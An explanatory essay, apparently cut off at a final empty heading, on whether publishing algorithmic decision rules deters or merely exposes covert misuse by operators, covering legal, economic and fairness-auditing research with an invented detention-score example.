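# Does making a system's decision rules transparent deter or expose misuse?

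## What the claim says and what it needs to be true

Public bodies and companies make many decisions about people using a decision procedure, which is a rule, score or statistical model that turns facts about a case into a decision or recommendation. Banks use one to grant loans, tax offices to choose whom to audit, and parole boards to estimate whether a prisoner will offend again. Some procedures are rule-based systems, in which people wrote the rules or points themselves. Others use machine learning, in which a computer works out the rule from past cases, and the result can contain far more numbers than a person could follow. The operator (the person or body that runs the system) nearly always knows more about it than the decision subject (the person the system makes a decision about).

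That gap leaves room for covert misuse, the use of a system for a purpose or in a way that its operator hides from people entitled to object. A benefits office might secretly target its inspections at one ethnic group, or a detention agency might hold people who should be released under its own rules. The usual proposed remedy is transparency, because misuse is harder to hide when people can read the rules. The idea is older than computers. *Brandeis Quote on Openness* (Schneier, 2005) traces its best-known wording to a 1913 magazine article by Louis Brandeis, later a US Supreme Court justice. Brandeis repeated the saying that sunlight is "the best of disinfectants" and electric light "the most efficient policeman".

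The claim has a weak form, that readable rules make covert misuse easier to find, and a strong form, that they prevent it. Brandeis's image of a disinfectant fits the weak form, exposure, in which someone outside the group responsible learns of misuse that has already happened. His image of a policeman fits the strong form, deterrence, in which the operator refrains from misuse because it expects punishment, shame or a bad conscience.

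Writers use both forms of the claim, often switching between them without saying so. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin keeps to the weak form in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), arguing that people can detect and debate possible bias much more easily in a model they can read. Kwon (2025), in *Democracy in the Dark*, makes the strong claim that transparency about AI "deters hidden abuses". The strong form also appears in OpenGlobalRights' essay *Why does algorithmic transparency matter and what can we do about it?*, which argues that public awareness of the fraud-detection tool behind the Dutch childcare benefit scandal could have prevented the injustice. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, combine the two forms when they list "exposing (and thereby deterring) bias" among the benefits of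 disclosure.

The strong form of the claim, that transparency deters misuse by exposing it, needs its own evidence. A long list of exposed abuses supports the weak form, that transparency exposes misuse. If anything, it counts against the strong form, because none of those abuses was deterred. A record with no known abuses is no easier to interpret, because perfect deterrence and perfect concealment would both produce it.

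### Four things that go by the name of transparency

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016) argues against treating the ability to see a system as the ability to know how it works and govern it. Part of the problem is that "transparency" can mean at least four things: a procedure simple enough to follow, published code or weights, an explanation supplied afterwards, or a record of use. A system can have any one of these without the others.

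Simplicity is a property of the procedure itself. An interpretable model, whether written by hand or learned from data, is small enough for a person to follow from input to output, but it can still be secret. Rudin points out that people use "black box" both for a function too complicated for anyone to understand and for one that is merely proprietary. A proprietary score may be simple enough to fit on an index card.

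Publication has the opposite weakness, because a company can release every weight of a neural network (the numbers it learned in training) without helping readers understand much about how it decides. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, observed that even when all the weights of a finished network are visible, nobody can tell from them how much each input contributed to the outcome. Researchers have since developed methods for interpreting parts of such networks, and Cofone and Strandburg think people exaggerate how far technical opacity rules out useful disclosure. Even so, publishing the weights falls far short of publishing a readable rule. Source code can reveal even less. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) note in *Accountable Algorithms* that the code for a machine-learned system may contain only the learning method, while the rule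 that decides cases came from the data.

A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after a decision, and it may not match what the model did. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in her data, so an explanation method could report that the model flagged a person for being black. That report would fit the model's predictions but describe a calculation the model never made. An operator could also give harmless reasons for a model that does use race. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, adds that an operator can pick, from many accurate explanations, the one that suits it. An explanation may also reassure people even if it contains no information. Weller describes a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no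 reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they gave the empty reason that they had to make copies.

The fourth thing is a usage log, which records who used a system, when, on whom and for what stated reason. It doesn't show how the procedure computes its results. A police force may log every search on a face recognition system whose model no outsider has examined, and a housing office may publish its full points table but keep no log. Outcome data, which record what the operator decided for whom, are also separate from the rule that produced the decisions.

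Who gets access also matters. Public disclosure shows the procedure to everyone, including the people subject to its decisions. Auditor access shows it only to a regulator, a court or an appointed examiner. Query access lets outsiders submit cases and see the answers, but not the model.

### Misuse, gaming and honest error

The main concern is misuse by a system's operator, but other people can misuse it as well. A developer may build in a function that the operator doesn't know about. An insider may break the operator's rules, as when a police officer uses their login to look up a former partner. These cases require different evidence. To catch its own staff, an operator needs a usage log and has good reason to keep one. When the operator itself misuses the system, evidence has to come from elsewhere, because the operator controls the log, the code and its own public statements.

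Decision subjects also have reasons to exploit what they learn about a procedure. Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as socially undesirable strategic behaviour that wins decision subjects good outcomes they do not merit. Their definition excludes an applicant who reads the criteria and pays off a debt to meet them. Gaming by decision subjects is the best-known argument against publishing rules, but it is a separate problem from covert misuse by the people making the decisions.

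Honest error is harder to distinguish from misuse because the two can look identical on paper. Rudin describes COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. If clerks mistype 1% of the inputs, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one mistake, and some of those mistakes will change a bail decision. A defendant who finds a wrong entry cannot tell from the form whether a clerk made it by accident or on purpose. The difference is what the operator knew and hid, and an error becomes covert misuse once the operator discovers it, says nothing and carries on. To establish that, investigators usually need evidence beyond the procedure itself, such as internal emails or a witness. The law has often relied on whistleblowers where outsiders lack information, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*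 recommends the same approach for algorithms.

### An invented points score, misused in four ways

Suppose an agency holds people in custody until their hearings and uses a five-item score to decide whom to release in the meantime. It publishes this table:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Conviction for a violent offence in the past ten years | 3 |
| Open criminal charge | 2 |
| Missed appointment with a court or the agency in the past two years | 2 |
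| No fixed address | 2 |
| No relative or sponsor in the area | 1 |

A total of four or less means release, and five or more means detention. Officers may override the result if they write down a reason. Marta, a detainee, missed one appointment and sleeps on friends' sofas. She has no convictions or charges, and her sister lives ten minutes away. Her total is four, so the agency should release her. But the director wants to hold more people than the rule allows and does not want the legislature to find out.

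One method is to change the weights. If having no fixed address counts for three points instead of two, Marta's total rises to five and she stays in custody. If the director prints the new figure in the public table, anyone who kept last year's copy can see the change, and the misuse is barely covert. A more careful director alters the software and leaves the table alone, so the table doesn't reveal the change. Marta could still catch it if the agency gave her a sheet with her own items and total, because her points under the published weights add up to four, not five. This is an advantage of a simple procedure, since nobody could run the same check on paper against a model with thousands of weights.

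The director could also leave the rule untouched and have officers enter false inputs. An officer ticks "no relative or sponsor in the area", and Marta again reaches five. The table and the sum are correct, so a reader of the published score can't detect the false entry. Marta knows about her sister and can object if she sees her sheet and someone listens.

When officers routinely override the system's recommendations, even the inputs show no tampering. Suppose 1,000 people score four or less in a year and officers hold 900 of them, each time noting "officer's judgement". Each file looks like a permissible exception, and the pattern appears only in outcome data, when someone compares the recommendations with the decisions. Individual complaints will not reliably reveal it because, as Kroll and colleagues observe, people who check the decisions made about them cannot be expected to report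 departures from the rule in their favour, and cannot see properties that exist only across many cases. If officers also used overrides to release their friends, the friends would have no reason to complain.

Finally, the director could send officers to arrest residents who have criticised the agency, and then score each of them correctly. As in any group, some will have five points or more and will stay in custody under a rule that everyone can read. The score cannot reveal this abuse, because the abuse lies in the choice of whom to arrest. A usage log with honest entries would help to uncover it.

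A reader of the published score could therefore see only one of these four misuses, the changed weights, and only if the agency published the weights it actually used. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who similarly calls for transparency of inputs and outputs instead of transparency in an algorithm's design. In this example, publication might also backfire, because a director who knows that critics study the table has a reason to leave it alone and work through overrides. Publication could then make misuse harder to see without reducing it.

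### The five conditions

Readable rules can expose and deter covert misuse if five conditions hold:

1. The misuse leaves a trace in the procedure, and not only in the inputs, the overrides or the choice of targets.
2. The procedure on show is the one that runs.
3. Someone able to read it does so.
4. The finding reaches someone with the power and the will to act.
5. The operator expects all this in advance.

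Exposing misuse requires the first three conditions. Correcting it also requires the fourth, and deterring it through fear of detection requires all five. The invented score shows how easily misuse can fail to meet the first condition.

It is difficult to prove from outside that the published procedure is the one in use. Kroll and colleagues write that however much an authority publishes, a person selected for a tax audit can still wonder whether the rule picked them or an official did so on a whim. Logs of what a program did are limited evidence, since someone with access can rewrite them. Random selection makes cheating even easier, because an operator can run a fair lottery thousands of times in a few minutes and announce the draw it likes best, and no one could detect this by reading the code. Some models also keep learning in use, so the disclosed version is out of date before anyone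 has studied it. Public registers, in which authorities list the algorithms they use, do not by themselves prove that the published and working procedures match. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a paper on German registers, notes that the body that registers a system is typically also the one that deploys it, and that the registers require no independent verification.

The claim also needs readers who can understand the rules and will take the trouble to check them. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, and that an organisation may share all its code and documentation without becoming transparent if the relevant people do not understand them. Even expert readers can miss a flaw. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that entered the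 public code of OpenSSL, a widely used security program, in 2011. It went unnoticed for two and a half years, although hundreds of thousands of web servers depended on that code and thousands of specialists worked with it. Heartbleed was an honest mistake, and deliberate concealment is presumably harder to spot. Kroll and colleagues mention a contest in which programmers write code that miscounts votes or skims money and still passes visual inspection by their peers. Unlike the long programs in these examples, a five-line table has no room for such tricks, so a simple procedure is far easier to check, though its simplicity does not ensure that anyone will check it.

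For the last two conditions the most useful account comes from research on political corruption. Lindstedt and Naurin (2005), in *Transparency and Corruption*, separate three ideas that people tend to run together. Transparency means that information is available to those who look for it, publicity means that it has reached a broad audience, and accountability means that the wrongdoer pays a price. In their model an official commits a corrupt act if

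BC > PrA × CA

where BC is the benefit the official sees in the act, PrA the probability of being held to account, and CA the cost in that event. Publishing a rule can affect behaviour in this model by raising PrA, which depends on a whole chain of events. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the first four conditions has a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it do. The probability of a sanction is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, and the penalty must be more than four times the benefit to deter anyone. If the director works through overrides, the first factor is close to zero, and a better-read table or a sterner legislature will hardly change the product.

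Lindstedt and Naurin tested their argument on 107 countries, using press freedom as the measure of transparency. A freer press was associated with substantially less corruption in countries with relatively free elections and high education. In less democratic countries with little education, the effect was minimal and statistically insignificant. The study compares countries, relies on subjective indices of corruption and does not examine algorithms, so it can only suggest that disclosure does little without sanctions.

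The probability in the formula is the operator's own estimate, which may be wrong. Directors may behave well because they wrongly expect auditors to check every table, or misuse the system because they do not know that a journalist already has the files. Conscience may also deter misuse. An official who would willingly let an opaque model disadvantage a minority might balk at writing "minus two points" next to the group's name, even in a document that no outsider will ever open. This kind of deterrence does not depend on detection, so it could survive the failure of all five conditions.

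## Arguments from law and economics for and against disclosure

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes the best legal case for transparency. Its argument rests on the fact that a written rule records what its author chose, while a manager who hires or lends on instinct need not record anything. To prove discrimination in a US court, a rejected applicant usually has to show which rule the employer applied and why. A manager may lie about that or may not know. The article cites experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but insisted afterwards that the others had made no difference.

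Statistics fill only part of the gap. When researchers sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more call-backs than identical ones with African-American-sounding names. That is strong evidence of discrimination among employers as a whole, but it doesn't prove that any particular employer discriminated. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court rejected statistics on race and death sentences for much the same reason and required proof of discrimination in the individual case.

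### Why an algorithm can be easier to question than a manager

Kleinberg and colleagues divide a hiring algorithm into the "screener", which scores each applicant, and the "trainer", the program that produces the screener from past cases. Before running the trainer, someone must choose an outcome to predict, the possible inputs and a set of past employees to learn from. Discrimination can enter through any of these choices, but each can also leave a record. Suppose a firm that wants fewer women chooses to predict punctuality, then tells a court that it values punctuality most. If the firm rewarded something else in years of performance reviews and promotions, the plaintiff's lawyers can use those records to challenge its claim.

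Investigators can also test the screener by changing one fact about an applicant and running the program again to see whether the decision changes, which they can't do with a human manager. An outside examiner could look for a penalty for women hidden in the code by training a new model on the firm's chosen outcome, inputs and data, then checking whether it predicts markedly better than the firm's. The examiner could also feed the trainer simulated data in which black applicants are the more productive group. If the resulting screener still preferred white applicants, the examiner would have reason to question the trainer. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that such malfeasance is "relatively feasible to detect" and so should be "correspondingly feasible to deter".

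This argument requires records and access, not a model that people can read. According to the article, nobody can determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code, and one has to run it. The law would have to make firms store every component, including the training data, and open it to examination. Without such safeguards, on the article's account, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Some systems, such as search engines and online advertising, retrain so often that the operator may keep no snapshot to examine. The argument therefore supports auditor access, but it gives little support to the idea that publishing a simple rule is enough.

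Retraining can also miss bias, because the examiner starts from the firm's own data. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately hires the least productive minority applicants for a while, to create a bad record for the whole group. A new model trained on that record would reproduce the bias and match the firm's predictions. To detect this, an examiner would have to compare the people in the data with everyone who had applied, which requires records well beyond the algorithm.

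### Operators with reasons to prefer secrecy

Operators have a motive to refuse disclosure because it brings them legal liability, embarrassment and a loss of discretion, while most of the benefits go to other people. Cofone and Strandburg analyse this motive as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another but knows more and wants something different. They treat the public as the principal and the operator as its agent. Private lenders and employers also count as agents, at least where anti-discrimination or consumer law gives them public duties.

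The conflict can arise without malice. A detention agency attracts much more blame for releasing someone who commits a crime than for locking up a harmless person, so it has reason to choose a score that detains too many people. Buying software doesn't remove that incentive, because the discretion passes to whoever designs or selects the software. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a CV-screening program that favoured men after Amazon trained it on its own hiring history, which also favoured men.

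An operator that wants to hide bias or laziness is likely to claim that disclosure would let applicants game the rule or competitors copy it. These are plausible excuses because both claims are sometimes true. New York City school officials have given both reasons for keeping details of their admissions lottery from parents.

Trade secrecy exists to let inventors recover their investment before others copy them, but Cofone and Strandburg find that this purpose is absent in many public systems. An agency that built its own score has no competitors, and a vendor contracted to build a custom system has already included its development costs in the price. The argument for secrecy is stronger when a company sells the same product to many customers. Even then, secrecy lacks its usual limit, which is that rivals can buy a product and take it apart to learn how it works. They cannot easily reconstruct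 a score from decisions scattered among thousands of strangers.

Cofone and Strandburg propose separating honest claims from self-serving ones by having operators of important systems publish an error profile, which shows how often the procedure wrongly favours people and how often it wrongly rejects them, both for the whole population and for each major group. These figures would not help an applicant cheat or a rival copy the procedure. However, an overall average could hide large differences between groups. A procedure that is wrong in 10% of all cases might be wrong 3% of the time for one group and 35% of the time for another, if the second group were about a fifth of the population.

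How much more the operator must reveal depends on the error profile. If errors of both kinds are rare in every group, outsiders have little reason to suspect the design. They have good reason when both kinds are common, and the operator then has little worth protecting, because a score that is usually wrong has little value as an invention and gaming can barely make it worse. In the difficult cases between these extremes, Cofone and Strandburg look for lopsided errors. Some are defensible. A food-aid office, for example, may reasonably prefer feeding a few ineligible families to turning away hungry ones. Where no such reason is apparent, or where one group suffers more errors than another, they would presume in favour of further disclosure and leave the operator to rebut the presumption. If the operator fails to do so, disclosure proceeds in stages, and the most sensitive details may go only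 to an auditor or a court.

An operator may refuse disclosure on the grounds that gaming would lead to undeserved benefits. If its procedure already grants many such benefits, it evidently tolerates that kind of mistake, and Cofone and Strandburg would suspect another motive for the refusal. They would also hold it against an operator if it had never measured its errors.

This trigger places little burden on the operator and is hard to object to, but much depends on whether the operator counts errors in the score or in the final decisions. In the invented detention agency, where officers overrode 900 of 1,000 recommendations to release, an error profile of the score would look acceptable, but a profile of the final decisions would reveal the problem. A law on error profiles would therefore have to specify final decisions. Errors are also often impossible to identify, because nobody finds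 out whether a detained person would have come to the hearing. Cofone and Strandburg would then use outcome data by group, which could reveal that officers were detaining one nationality far more than others, but probably not that they were arresting a few dozen critics.

### The gaming objection and the replies to it

People do game rules, though operators may also use gaming as an excuse. Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command, argues against public disclosure in *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026). Once people can see which inputs affect a score, they can work on those inputs instead of what the score is meant to measure. Talbert's examples are credit scoring, which has led to an industry of score-improvement services, and web search, where publishers write for the ranking formula. The people being evaluated can usually adapt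 faster than the institution can revise its rule.

Talbert considers public disclosure risky when decision subjects have strong incentives to beat the system, they can work out how inputs affect decisions, and the rule measures its real target imperfectly. When all three conditions hold, Talbert recommends showing the system to regulators, auditors and vetted researchers, and telling the public only that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used. De Laat had taken a similar position in 2017, supporting full transparency for oversight bodies but usually not for the public, partly because people could game the system.

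Talbert admits that auditor-only disclosure makes it harder for individuals to challenge decisions, and that the quality of an audit is limited by how well the agency understands what it receives. Critics may also object that regulators sometimes fail to act, which is when the public most needs the information. Talbert answers that publication would hand enforcement to people who are not accountable for the results, and that the remedy is stronger auditors, compulsory reporting of group disparities to regulators, and better rights to challenge decisions. That answer works best for a private company with a regulator above it, because when a government agency misuses its own system, the auditor may report to the same minister as the agency. Cofone and Strandburg, who also accept auditor-only disclosure in some cases, think review by an expert agency makes most sense for private operators.

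They also think that gaming is possible less often than operators claim. In their account, a disclosure creates a serious risk only if four things are true:

- The procedure measures what it is meant to measure loosely enough to leave room for manoeuvre.
- The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
- Changing them costs people less than they stand to gain.
- The change improves their score without making them any more deserving.

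In the invented detention score, this narrows the objection to two of the five items. Nobody can undo a violent conviction from six years ago or remove a criminal charge by reading the table. A person can avoid points for missed appointments by attending them, which is what the agency wants. Only the address and the local sponsor are easy to fake, with a letter from a friend. The fear of gaming might justify checking those two items more carefully, but not hiding the other three.

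Cofone and Strandburg argue that an accurate measure is generally hard to game because faking the quality it measures is about as difficult as having it. They imagine a charity that wants devoted staff. If it looks for applicants who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, it can safely publish the criterion, because almost nobody would volunteer that much just to get the job. If it accepts a single ten-hour stint, applicants can easily fake devotion, but the criterion was a poor one anyway. Some accurate measures can still be gamed. For example, police may identify gang members very accurately by watching who enters a hideout, until the gang learns of it and moves. Cofone and Strandburg also concede that for moderately accurate procedures, a secret rule is sometimes the best one available.

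*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a mathematical model to compare a firm that hides its algorithm with one that reveals it to users who respond in their own interest. Under a broad set of conditions, the firm does better by revealing the algorithm, even when the hidden version relied mostly on features that merely correlate with what the firm wants and that users could easily improve. Disclosure lets the firm steer users towards improving the features it values, and in some cases the algorithm's predictions become more accurate. Users do not always gain, so a disclosure policy meant to protect them could benefit the firm at their expense. The model shows that disclosure need not harm the operator, but it is theoretical and does not show how often disclosure helps. Nor does it establish whether a firm with something to hide would reveal its algorithm.

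### Simple models or targeted explanations

Giving an auditor access doesn't settle what the auditor should demand. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares a policy of allowing only models simple enough to understand completely with a looser one that allows complex models but regulates a short description of them.

Their main example has two players. A lender wants the most accurate predictions of who will repay. A regulator also values accuracy, but dislikes a gap between the average scores of majority and minority applicants. The lender's best model is too complex for the regulator to take in, so the regulator sees only a summary. To make one, an analyst fits a simple linear formula to the model's scores using a handful of variables, and reports how strongly each variable pushes the scores up or down. The game then has two moves:

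1. The regulator sets the terms. It may insist on a simple linear model with a few variables, or allow any model whose summary matches values that it chooses.
2. The lender studies its data and picks the model that best serves its own aims within those terms.

A regulator that insists on a simple model controls the whole model but sacrifices accuracy. If it allows a complex model and regulates only a summary of it, the lender complies on the part the summary covers and does as it likes with the rest. Suppose a company lets a hiring manager use a complex model that considers applicants' degrees and career gaps, but the summary covers only degrees. The manager can still penalise career gaps as heavily as before, so women will still lose out if they have more of them.

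The company should therefore ask about career gaps. More generally, Blattner and colleagues show that the best summary targets the suspected conflict of interest. If the regulator is worried about a disparity between groups, it should choose the variables that best predict group membership, even if others predict repayment better. Most explanation tools are instead designed to capture as much as possible of a model's average behaviour, and can miss the behaviour that concerns the regulator.

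The choice between the two policies comes down to one comparison. Call the lender's ideal model L and the regulator's ideal model R. Write Err(·) for the average squared error that remains after approximating something as well as possible with a simple formula in a few variables. The regulator does better with a complex model and a regulated summary if and only if

Err(L − R) < Err(R)

Full simplicity is best for the regulator when the disagreement between lender and regulator is harder to capture in a simple formula than the regulator's own ideal model is. This can happen because the two sides differ in large and complicated ways, or because a simple model predicts almost as well as a complex one. Blattner and colleagues expect this to be unusual, since lender and regulator agree about much of what makes a good borrower, while repayment may depend on hundreds of details. If the two sides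 differ only in which population they care about, and would make the same prediction for any given person, there is no disagreement to summarise and simplicity only makes the regulator worse off.

Blattner and colleagues tried the policies on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models used 518 variables, and the simple models and summaries used five. The simulated lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses, and tested the results on files they had held back from training.

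| What the regulator allows the lender | Majority approval rate minus minority rate (percentage points) | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Only a simple five-variable model | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Any model, with a general-purpose summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Any model, with a targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted summary nearly closed the approval gap and reduced accuracy less than the simple model did. Even when the regulator designed the simple model itself, the gap was 1.00 point and the error was 0.1142. With the targeted summary, average predicted repayment still differed between the groups by about four percentage points, down from about ten. That difference could matter if a lender also used the score to set interest rates or credit limits.

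These results weaken the case for simplicity as a general rule, but they apply less well to covert misuse. The lender in the model has different aims from the regulator but pursues them within the terms, and does not submit one model and run another. The regulator also knows what kind of conflict to look for. Unanticipated misuse could go undetected in the part of a complex model that the summary leaves out, whereas a five-variable model has no such part. A regulator might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to reduce this risk. The loss may be small, because Cofone and Strandburg say the gap in performance between opaque and explainable models often is.

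### When exposure becomes deterrence

The word "hence" does a lot of work in Kleinberg and colleagues' step from detecting malfeasance to deterring it. By Lindstedt and Naurin's condition for corruption, turned round, the threat of punishment deters misuse when

p × F > G

where p is the probability of a sanction as the operator perceives it, F is the penalty and G is the gain from misuse. The probability p is the product of the first four of the five conditions, and it matters a good deal which of them is weak.

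In a purely illustrative case, the chance that the misuse leaves a trace in the procedure is 0.9, and the chance that the disclosed procedure is the one in use is 0.8. The chance that a competent person reads it is 0.3, and the chance that the finding reaches someone who acts on it is 0.5. Each figure assumes that the conditions before it hold, so multiplying them gives the chance of a penalty, 0.108. If the penalty is five times the gain, the operator's expected penalty is 0.54 of the gain, and the misuse still leaves a net gain on average. The table shows what happens when one or two of the figures improve.

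| Illustrative case | Probability of sanction | Expected penalty, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.108 | 0.54 |
| Trace and match both certain | 0.150 | 0.75 |
| Action on a finding certain | 0.216 | 1.08 |
| Chance of a competent reader raised to 0.9 | 0.324 | 1.62 |

On these numbers, perfecting the disclosure alone does not deter misuse, because the operator's gain would exceed the expected penalty even if every misuse left a trace in the rule and the published rule were certain to be the real one. Tripling the chance that a competent person reads the rule makes the expected penalty larger than the gain. A legislature could get the same effect without more readers by raising the penalty to more than nine times the gain, provided the penalty falls on the person who gains. If an agency pays compensation out of public funds while the director keeps a promotion,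 the director's own F may be close to zero.

The same calculation applies to the question of who should see the rule. Publication lets many people read it, but most lack the skill or the time, and few can punish anyone. An auditor with a duty to read the rule and the power to impose sanctions could make both detection and punishment more likely. But if only the auditor sees the rule, no one else can catch what it misses when it is short of staff or too friendly with the operator. Cofone and Strandburg warn that every intermediary brings its own principal-agent problem. Publishing what can be published safely, and giving the auditor the rest, avoids relying entirely on one reader.

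Because p is the operator's own estimate, extra readers deter only an operator who knows about them. If a newspaper hires two data reporters without the operator's knowledge, and the real chance of a competent reading rises from 0.3 to 0.9, exposure becomes three times as likely but deterrence does not change. An audit programme that officials know about in advance changes their estimate directly, so field experiments on announced audits test the strong claim better than counts of scandals do.

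## What an auditor can prove about a model

Announcing an audit will not deter an operator who knows that the auditor cannot detect misuse. What an auditor can find depends on its access and on the kind of model. Computer scientists have worked out some of the limits mathematically. Most of their results concern one kind of misuse, hidden bias against a group, which they measure by demographic parity.

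A model satisfies demographic parity if it gives the same share of each group a favourable decision. Any departure is the difference between two rates:

gap = P(favourable decision | group A) − P(favourable decision | group B)

If a score recommends release for 60% of detainees of one nationality and 45% of another, the gap between the two rates is 0.15. The gap ranges from −1, when everyone in the second group and nobody in the first gets a favourable decision, to +1 in the opposite case. Auditors can calculate it from the decisions, without knowing who would have repaid a loan or come to a hearing. But a gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that justify different decisions.

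### What a limited number of answers leaves open

The obvious way for a regulator with query access to check a lender's model is to submit randomly chosen applicants from each group and compare the approval rates. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, calculate that this takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, where ε is the error the regulator will accept. For an error of one percentage point, that is roughly 10,000 queries.

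The resulting estimate describes the model that was tested, and the lender could pass the audit and then install a different one. Companies have cheated on tests of other products. Kroll and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests.

Yan and Zhang's framework allows for a switch of this kind. They assume that the regulator knows what type of model the lender uses, such as a linear formula, but not the particular model. After the audit, the lender may switch to another model of the same type, as long as it gives the same answers to every question the regulator has asked, since the regulator could ask again. The regulator finds the largest and smallest gaps among all the models that meet these conditions. If both lie within ε of its estimate, the audit is "manipulation-proof", because no permitted switch can make the estimate wrong by more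 than ε.

An estimate based on random queries can become wrong if the lender changes its model after the audit. In a version of Yan and Zhang's example, the lender rejects everyone in group B. Group A has 20,000 people, and the regulator checks 10,000 of them at random. This lets the regulator estimate the gap in approval rates between the groups to within about one percentage point. But if the model is flexible enough to treat each applicant separately, the lender can later change its decisions on the 10,000 people the regulator didn't check, which can move the gap by up to 50 percentage points.

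The regulator needs far fewer queries if it knows that the model is linear, which means that the model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cut-off, as a points table does. Each answer then narrows down the weights, so the regulator also learns about applicants it never asked about. Under favourable assumptions about the data, the number of queries grows only in proportion to d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of inputs and ε is the error allowed. If one ignores the constant factors in both formulas, ten inputs and an error of one percentage point require about 46 queries, compared with 10,000 for random sampling. Once it reaches that accuracy, the regulator has more or less reconstructed the model.

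The invented detention score is simpler still. Its five yes-or-no items allow only 32 combinations, so an auditor could submit all 32 and learn the complete rule. The agency could not then switch to a different rule without contradicting an earlier answer. This works only if the auditor knows that the score has no other inputs. If the software also reads each detainee's nationality, 32 queries that all give the same nationality will not reveal that. The auditor therefore needs some reliable disclosure about the model before queries can prove much.

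### Why simple models are easier to pin down

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied the opposite extreme, a model so flexible that it can fit any pattern of decisions. They proved that the distance between the largest and smallest gap still possible after the audit is

remaining uncertainty = 2 − (share of group A sampled + share of group B sampled)

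If the auditor samples 10% of each group, the remaining uncertainty about the gap in approval rates is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, and the auditor checks 100 from each and finds 50 approvals in both, so the sample shows no gap. The lender can still approve or reject any of the other 900 in each group. If it approves all of them in group A and rejects all of them in group B, the approval rates are 95% and 5%, and the gap is 0.9. If it does the reverse, the gap is −0.9, so the two extremes are 1.8 apart.

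When a model is complex enough to follow any possible rule, an auditor can't infer anything about other applicants from its answer about one. No way of choosing queries can therefore beat random sampling, and only the number of people sampled from each group matters. An operator that refuses to say what type of model it uses hinders this kind of audit just as much, because the auditor must then allow for every possible rule.

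Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness an operator can add after passing an audit. In their smallest example, with 12 people, a company doubles the gap from one third to two thirds without changing any answer the auditor saw. For a fully flexible model, the operator can always increase the gap by at least

(N − B) / s

where N is the number of decisions it would want to change, B the number the auditor checks, and s the size of the larger group. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B. To favour group A as much as possible, it would change 400 rejections in A and 500 approvals in B, which makes N 900. An auditor with 200 queries can block 200 of those changes if it knows exactly where to look. The other 700 are enough to widen the gap from 0.1 to 0.8.

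Real models are less flexible than this, so Godinot and colleagues tested four types: linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They used three datasets and about 500 combinations of model type and settings, and had the auditor query a random 10% of each dataset. Linear models left the auditor with little uncertainty on COMPAS, which covers 6,172 defendants, and AdultIncome, which covers 22,268 people from a census. High-capacity models, which are better able to fit arbitrary patterns, left far more. Uncertainty came close to its maximum on AdultIncome, but the effect was weaker on COMPAS. The third dataset covered only 395 students, and even simple models were hard to audit on it because they can fit almost any pattern when there are few cases.

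This is the strongest formal support for the claim that simpler rules are harder to misuse in secret. It shows that simplicity can help an auditor who never reads the model, because a simple model's behaviour on a few cases constrains its behaviour on the rest. But this benefit depends on the model's capacity relative to the number of cases, which is only loosely related to whether a person can follow the model. In these tests, decision trees with enough branches were among the hardest models to audit, even though decision trees are generally considered readable.

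The tests also show why a regulator might not want to let the operator choose the model. On COMPAS and AdultIncome, the settings that gave the best predictions on new data also produced models that were easy to audit, so an honest operator would probably choose one of those. But an operator that wanted to hide something could usually pick the settings that were hardest to audit and lose less than 1% in accuracy. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing a simple type of model. That requirement could reduce accuracy by more than 1% if a complex model predicts better, as in the credit simulations by Blattner and colleagues.

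The mathematical results assume that the auditor knows which group each person belongs to, that the decisions are yes or no, and that the only form of misuse is a gap between groups. Unless the model can fit anything, the auditor also needs a truthful statement of the model's type. The uncertainty is a worst case and doesn't measure how often operators switch models after an audit. If the lender keeps the same model, an ordinary random sample gives a good estimate of the gap between groups, however complex the model is.

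### When the operator gives false answers

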